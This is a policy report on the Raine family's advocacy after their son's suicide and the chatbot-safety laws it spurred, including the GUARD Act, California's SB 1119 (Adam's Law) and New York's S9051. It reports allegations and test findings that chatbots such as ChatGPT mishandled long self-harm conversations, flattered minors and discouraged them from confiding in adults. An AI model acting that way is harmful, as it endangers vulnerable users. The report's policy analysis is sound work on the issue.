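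A test by Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab is closer to what allegedly happened to Adam. They reported in November 2025 that ChatGPT and rival chatbots often handled a single explicit message about self-harm well but did much worse in long conversations where warning signs appeared gradually. OpenAI reported better results for an October update to GPT-5, which it said gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult self-harm conversations, up from 77%, and stayed above 95% reliability in long ones. OpenAI designed and graded those tests itself, and all of these results predate age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens.

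*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported that when the states sued in October 2026, OpenAI said that no system can be perfect but that its age-specific protections led the industry. This response fell far short of the guarantee the Raines had asked for.

### The federal inquiry and the bills

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry on September 11, 2025, five days before Raine testified. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from engagement and inform parents. The commission can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. These studies can take years. Similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 led to a report in September 2024.

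The Raines supported the GUARD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Maria Raine spoke at its launch in October 2025, with her husband beside her. According to CT Mirror (2025), she said Adam would be alive if OpenAI had not weakened its safeguards, a claim OpenAI disputes in court.

As the U.S. Congress published it in May 2026, the amended bill would:

- require age verification for AI companions and bar minors from using them
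- make every chatbot disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional
- create a crime of offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it induces minors to commit suicide or harm themselves, with fines of up to $250,000 per offense
- allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the age and disclosure rules

The ban covers chatbots that simulate a relationship or emotional interaction in certain ways, such as engaging with a user's emotional disclosures. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) overstated it as a ban on chatbots interacting with anyone under 18. The ban would probably cover ChatGPT as Adam used it but might not cover a version that only helped with homework, so the bill could push companies to sell the two as separate products.

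Critics doubt that companies would bother. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill would in effect keep children off chatbots entirely and leave parents no say. EFF warns that the definition might cover even a customer service bot that responds with empathy. That example seems a little strained, since the bill exempts software that gives limited replies and can't go beyond a narrow purpose.

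The GUARD Act would meet only some of Raine's written demands. It includes penalties but does not require safety testing before release or alerts to parents. It also lacks a private right of action, which would let injured families sue under it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Maria Raine attended the vote, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), and two House members introduced a companion bill that day. The Senate bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote at the end of June, and it does not appear to have had one since. If it fails to pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

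Before the committee vote, the Raines and two other bereaved or affected mothers sent senators a letter, signed by hundreds of people, urging them not to replace the GUARD Act with proposals that put most of the burden on children and parents. Axios took this as a reference to the CHATBOT Act by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, which OpenAI supports. That bill relies on family accounts, which teenagers would need a parent's consent to open and which a parent would have to manage for children under 13, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*.

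The AI LEAD Act would do more for families who want to sue. It would classify AI systems as products, a point the Raines still have to argue in California, and let individuals bring federal product liability claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the Raines' suit, among the bill's endorsers, but neither the Raines nor their foundation. Senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows no progress beyond referral to committee.

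On June 29, 2026, the House instead voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, a wider online safety package that includes parental controls for chatbots, Roll Call reported. A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, setting up a conflict with the House, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Could Congress override the states?

While these bills waited, some Republicans and the White House tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but House Republicans considered reviving the idea in that year's defense bill, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) noted. In a letter opposing the effort, California congresswoman Matsui (2025) cited Adam's death as a reason to let states act.

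Raine's testimony and written answers don't mention the issue. The GUARD Act, which he and his wife support, would keep any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as the Act does.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The order directs the Justice Department and other agencies to act against those laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). The White House said it would not target laws that protect children. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order.

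Congress can override state laws, which an executive order can't do by itself. In a June 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), state lawmakers opposed a three-year block on certain state AI laws in the proposed Great American AI Act. The KIDS Act would instead let states pass stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its exceptions for child safety, such a law could undo protections that parents had already won from states.

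## What did the Raines seek from state legislatures, and what became law?

In October 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign AB 1064, a strict bill on chatbots for minors, but he vetoed it. Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which the Raines had also campaigned for and the legislature had named Adam's Law. New York enacted its own law in October 2026, after Maria Raine had visited Albany. Neither law guarantees that a company will tell parents when their child talks about suicide, a requirement the Raines are asking a court to impose on OpenAI.

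### Two California bills in 2025

State senator Steve Padilla introduced the milder bill, SB 243, in January 2025, before Adam died. Megan Garcia was already campaigning for it because of the death of her son Sewell. The bill gained support after the Raines' lawsuit made Adam's death national news.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companion chatbots broadly, and the definition probably covers ChatGPT. The law requires fairly little of companies. They must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and suggest a break at least every three hours.

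Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 was much stricter. According to the text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), it would have barred companies from offering a child a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behavior such as encouraging self-harm, discouraging the child from seeking an adult's help, or putting validation ahead of accuracy or safety. The bill's opening findings cited the Raines' allegations against OpenAI.

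On October 6, the Raines wrote to Newsom that they believed AB 1064 would help save young lives. Another 153 bereaved parents asked him in a separate letter to sign that bill and one on social media warnings, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety* (2025). Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, which in California means that it promoted the bill as an outside group.

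### Why did Newsom veto AB 1064?

Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on October 13. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), he called the conversations it targeted "abhorrent" but feared the bill's restrictions could amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on another bill in 2026.

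A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had made much the same case. It argued that a general-purpose chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss tips to a child without knowing that the child had an eating disorder, and that companies would shut out everyone under 18 because none could rule this out. The coalition also asked how a chatbot that had to put accuracy first should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa. Other critics said the bill would make companies and regulators the judges of what is true, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

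The objection about guarantees is a strong one, because a chatbot's replies vary and nobody can test them all. But companies had another way to comply. AB 1064 covered a chatbot only if it did all of the following:

- remembered users in order to personalize its replies
- asked unprompted questions about emotions
- kept up a dialogue about personal matters

A company could have removed one of these features for minors and kept the homework help. AB 1064's definition was also narrower than the one in SB 243, which Newsom signed the same day. His concern about breadth therefore fits what AB 1064 prohibited better than which chatbots it covered.

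Both sides lobbied hard, but their spending is hard to determine. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" without itemizing the sum. TechNet, a trade group, ran social media ads urging people to ask for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). On the other side, more than 90 organizations and individuals wrote to Newsom in support of AB 1064 and the social media bill. California's lobbying disclosures list the bills an organization worked on but don't divide its spending among them, so there may be no exact figure for AB 1064.

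### The ballot measure with OpenAI

In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, the company the Raines were suing, jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbot safety. A coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations objected to both the measure and the way the two had proposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The coalition wanted the legislature to write the rules. California legislators generally can't amend a voter-approved law unless the measure allows it, so any weak provisions might have been hard to fix.

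Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort. It isn't clear whether the Raines took a position on it. But the committee's analysts wrote that SB 1119 and its companion bill, AB 2023, sought to build on the measure's framework, so part of Adam's Law comes from a proposal OpenAI helped put forward.

### How did SB 1119 become law?

Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried AB 2023, which was identical to SB 1119 as of April. That month, Maria Raine joined the legislators at a press conference in Sacramento and testified at a hearing, according to Wicks (2026). Kate Wolffe of the Sacramento Bee reported that Raine had come to support both bills.

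The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called the requirements too prescriptive and burdensome. In an April analysis reproduced by CalMatters (2026), they also argued that no one could tell what counts as "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child" when the term covers small children through 17-year-olds. TechNet objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups.

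Some child-safety groups thought the bill was too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it in April because it did not stop companies from emotionally manipulating children to keep them coming back. By July the institute was willing to support the bill if legislators strengthened it. Children Now and Encode supported it but also wanted it strengthened.

Legislators made concessions to both sides between the June draft and the final version. They added bans on simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. They also removed the express right to punitive damages, made audits less frequent, and exempted companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032.

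The final votes were 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that legislators set AB 2023 aside on August 30, so only SB 1119 went to the governor. Newsom signed it on September 10. In Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, the Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward".

### What does Adam's Law require?

Most of the duties in SB 1119, as enacted, begin on July 1, 2027. From then on, companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. This partly meets Matthew Raine's request to senators for legally required safety testing.

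A company that lets children use its chatbot must also turn off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications by default. It must limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day. It can store conversations for users aged 16 and 17 to continue later, provided it doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

Only a parent can change these defaults, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. The limits therefore also protect children whose parents, like the Raines, don't know there is anything to supervise. The daily limit is a little over half the time that Adam, according to the lawsuit, was spending with ChatGPT by March 2025.

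The company must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, flattering a child excessively or discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern. A single bad reply doesn't necessarily break the law if the company took reasonable precautions, which is probably why Newsom could accept SB 1119 after rejecting AB 1064.

The protections for minors depend on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking whether a user is a minor. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. To determine age, it can use the age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends to the app. A child whose device reports the wrong age could still get the adult version.

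### Must a company tell a parent?

Padilla's press release listed "provisions requiring notice to a parent" if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The enacted text is weaker because it lets a company comply without telling a parent. When a company determines that a child is in such danger, it must notify a parent whose account is linked, give the child a streamlined way to connect with a crisis helpline, or do both.

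The June draft required companies to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours if there was a substantial risk of harm. The final version covers fewer dangers and bars notifications that could put the child at risk of serious harm. That exception is sensible for children whose parents contribute to the problem, but it doesn't explain why a company can skip the alert in every other family.

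The duty to notify parents is firmer if a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The company must then notify a parent where practicable, whether or not the accounts are linked, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This would help parents who, like the Raines, have to find out afterwards what their child had been saying.

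SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in the duties toward known minors. It deletes those in SB 243, including the break reminders, and sets no delayed start date for the deletion. Under California's usual rule, the deletion would take effect on January 1, 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin. SB 243's crisis protocol will remain in force throughout.

### What did New York do?

New York already required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S9051 in January 2026 to address the design of the chatbots themselves. She worked on it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate.

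In May, Maria Raine took part in AI Week, a program of events at the state Capitol that Gonzalez co-hosted. Pluribus News' *New York lawmakers expand chatbot protections for kids* reported that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in early June. The Assembly passed it the next day. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) also described the final passage as unanimous, and praised legislators for acting in a year when, it said, the industry had "killed or gutted" similar bills in other states.

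Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on October 28, during her reelection campaign (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The final bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and provides "ongoing, adaptive responses", which clearly includes ChatGPT. The bill exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools, but in most cases only if they can't respond on other subjects.

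The law bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user, facilitate suicide, or encourage the user to keep secrets or avoid seeking help from an appropriate adult. It also may not use health or personal information from an earlier session, or information the user shared more than 12 hours earlier.

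Companies must check users' ages before offering these features. They can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but they need more than that to treat someone as an adult. They must also offer a way to verify age that either doesn't require government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

The Business Council, the state's main business lobby, opposed an earlier version, arguing in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill would effectively bar minors from educational and general-purpose tools. That seems overstated for the final law, since a company can still offer minors a plainer chatbot. But the memory rule could hurt useful products. A tutoring program that remembered a student's dyslexia from the previous week would seem to violate it. New York's law also lacks California's general allowance for companies that took reasonable measures.

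### One teenager under four measures

Suppose a 16-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for months and tells it about suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot discourages the teenager from telling a parent. The table compares what each measure would require in this case, assuming its duties are in force.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 1119 | New York S9051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the chatbot? | Probably | Yes, if the chatbot has all three companion features in the bill | Probably (same definition as SB 243) | Yes |
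| What must the company do? | Follow a crisis protocol and refer the teenager to a crisis service | Keep the chatbot from minors if it could foreseeably act this way | Make a crisis referral, take reasonable measures against such replies, and limit memory and time by default | Not provide a chatbot feature that discourages minors from seeking help |
| Is a parent told? | No | No | Perhaps, if accounts are linked and the danger is imminent, but the company can offer a helpline connection instead | No |
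| Who can sue? | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general, or the child or a parent on the child's behalf | Public prosecutors, or a child who suffers actual harm or a parent on the child's behalf | The attorney general only |
| For how much? | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $25,000 per violation for the state; actual and punitive damages for families | Up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; actual damages for families | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and other relief |

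SB 243 protects this teenager least, because it doesn't expressly forbid a chatbot to discourage someone from confiding in a parent. New York's new law forbids this outright but gives the family no way to sue over it. SB 1119 allows such a suit, but doesn't say how parents would bring one if the child has died. California's general law on survival actions, which the Raines already rely on, would probably let the parents bring the child's claim.

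SB 1119 also leaves existing legal claims in place, so it doesn't block suits like the Raines'. It does little to help their suit, though, because its main duties begin more than two years after Adam's death.

Matthew Raine wants chatbots to stop the conversation altogether, which none of the four measures would require. Another 2026 California bill, AB 1988, came closer. According to the April analysis, it would require a chatbot to pause for 20 minutes if a user kept expressing an intent to harm themselves or others.

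### How much influence did the Raines have?

The Raines' influence is clearest in California. Legislators cited their case in AB 1064, invited Maria Raine to speak for SB 1119 and named the law after her son. Several of its provisions also match the family's allegations, especially those on memory, flattery and discouraging children from confiding in adults.

But Newsom committed to a 2026 bill in the same message in which he vetoed the one the Raines wanted. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had introduced their 2025 bills before Adam died. AB 1064's findings also cited Garcia's case, and the committee analysts for SB 1119 cited a letter in which 42 state attorneys general warned AI developers about sycophantic and delusional answers.

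The voting record offers slight evidence that opinion changed. Kate Sanchez, a Republican assemblymember, voted against AB 1064 when it first reached the Assembly floor, before the Raines sued. She voted for it in September 2025 and became a coauthor of SB 1119 the next year. But the Senate had narrowed AB 1064 between her two votes, so she may have been responding more to the amendments than to Adam's story.

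Maria Raine arrived in New York about four months after Gonzalez had introduced the bill. When it passed, Common Sense Media thanked her for speaking out, along with the bill's authors and the attorney general, but gave the most credit to the thousands of New York parents who had called, emailed or visited Albany. Common Sense Media had contributed to that effort by organizing two lobby days and keeping in almost daily contact with legislators and their staff.

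The Adam Raine Foundation is much less visible in this work than Adam's parents. The April analysis does not list the foundation among the supporters of SB 1119, and Padilla's press release identifies Matthew and Maria Raine only as Adam's parents.
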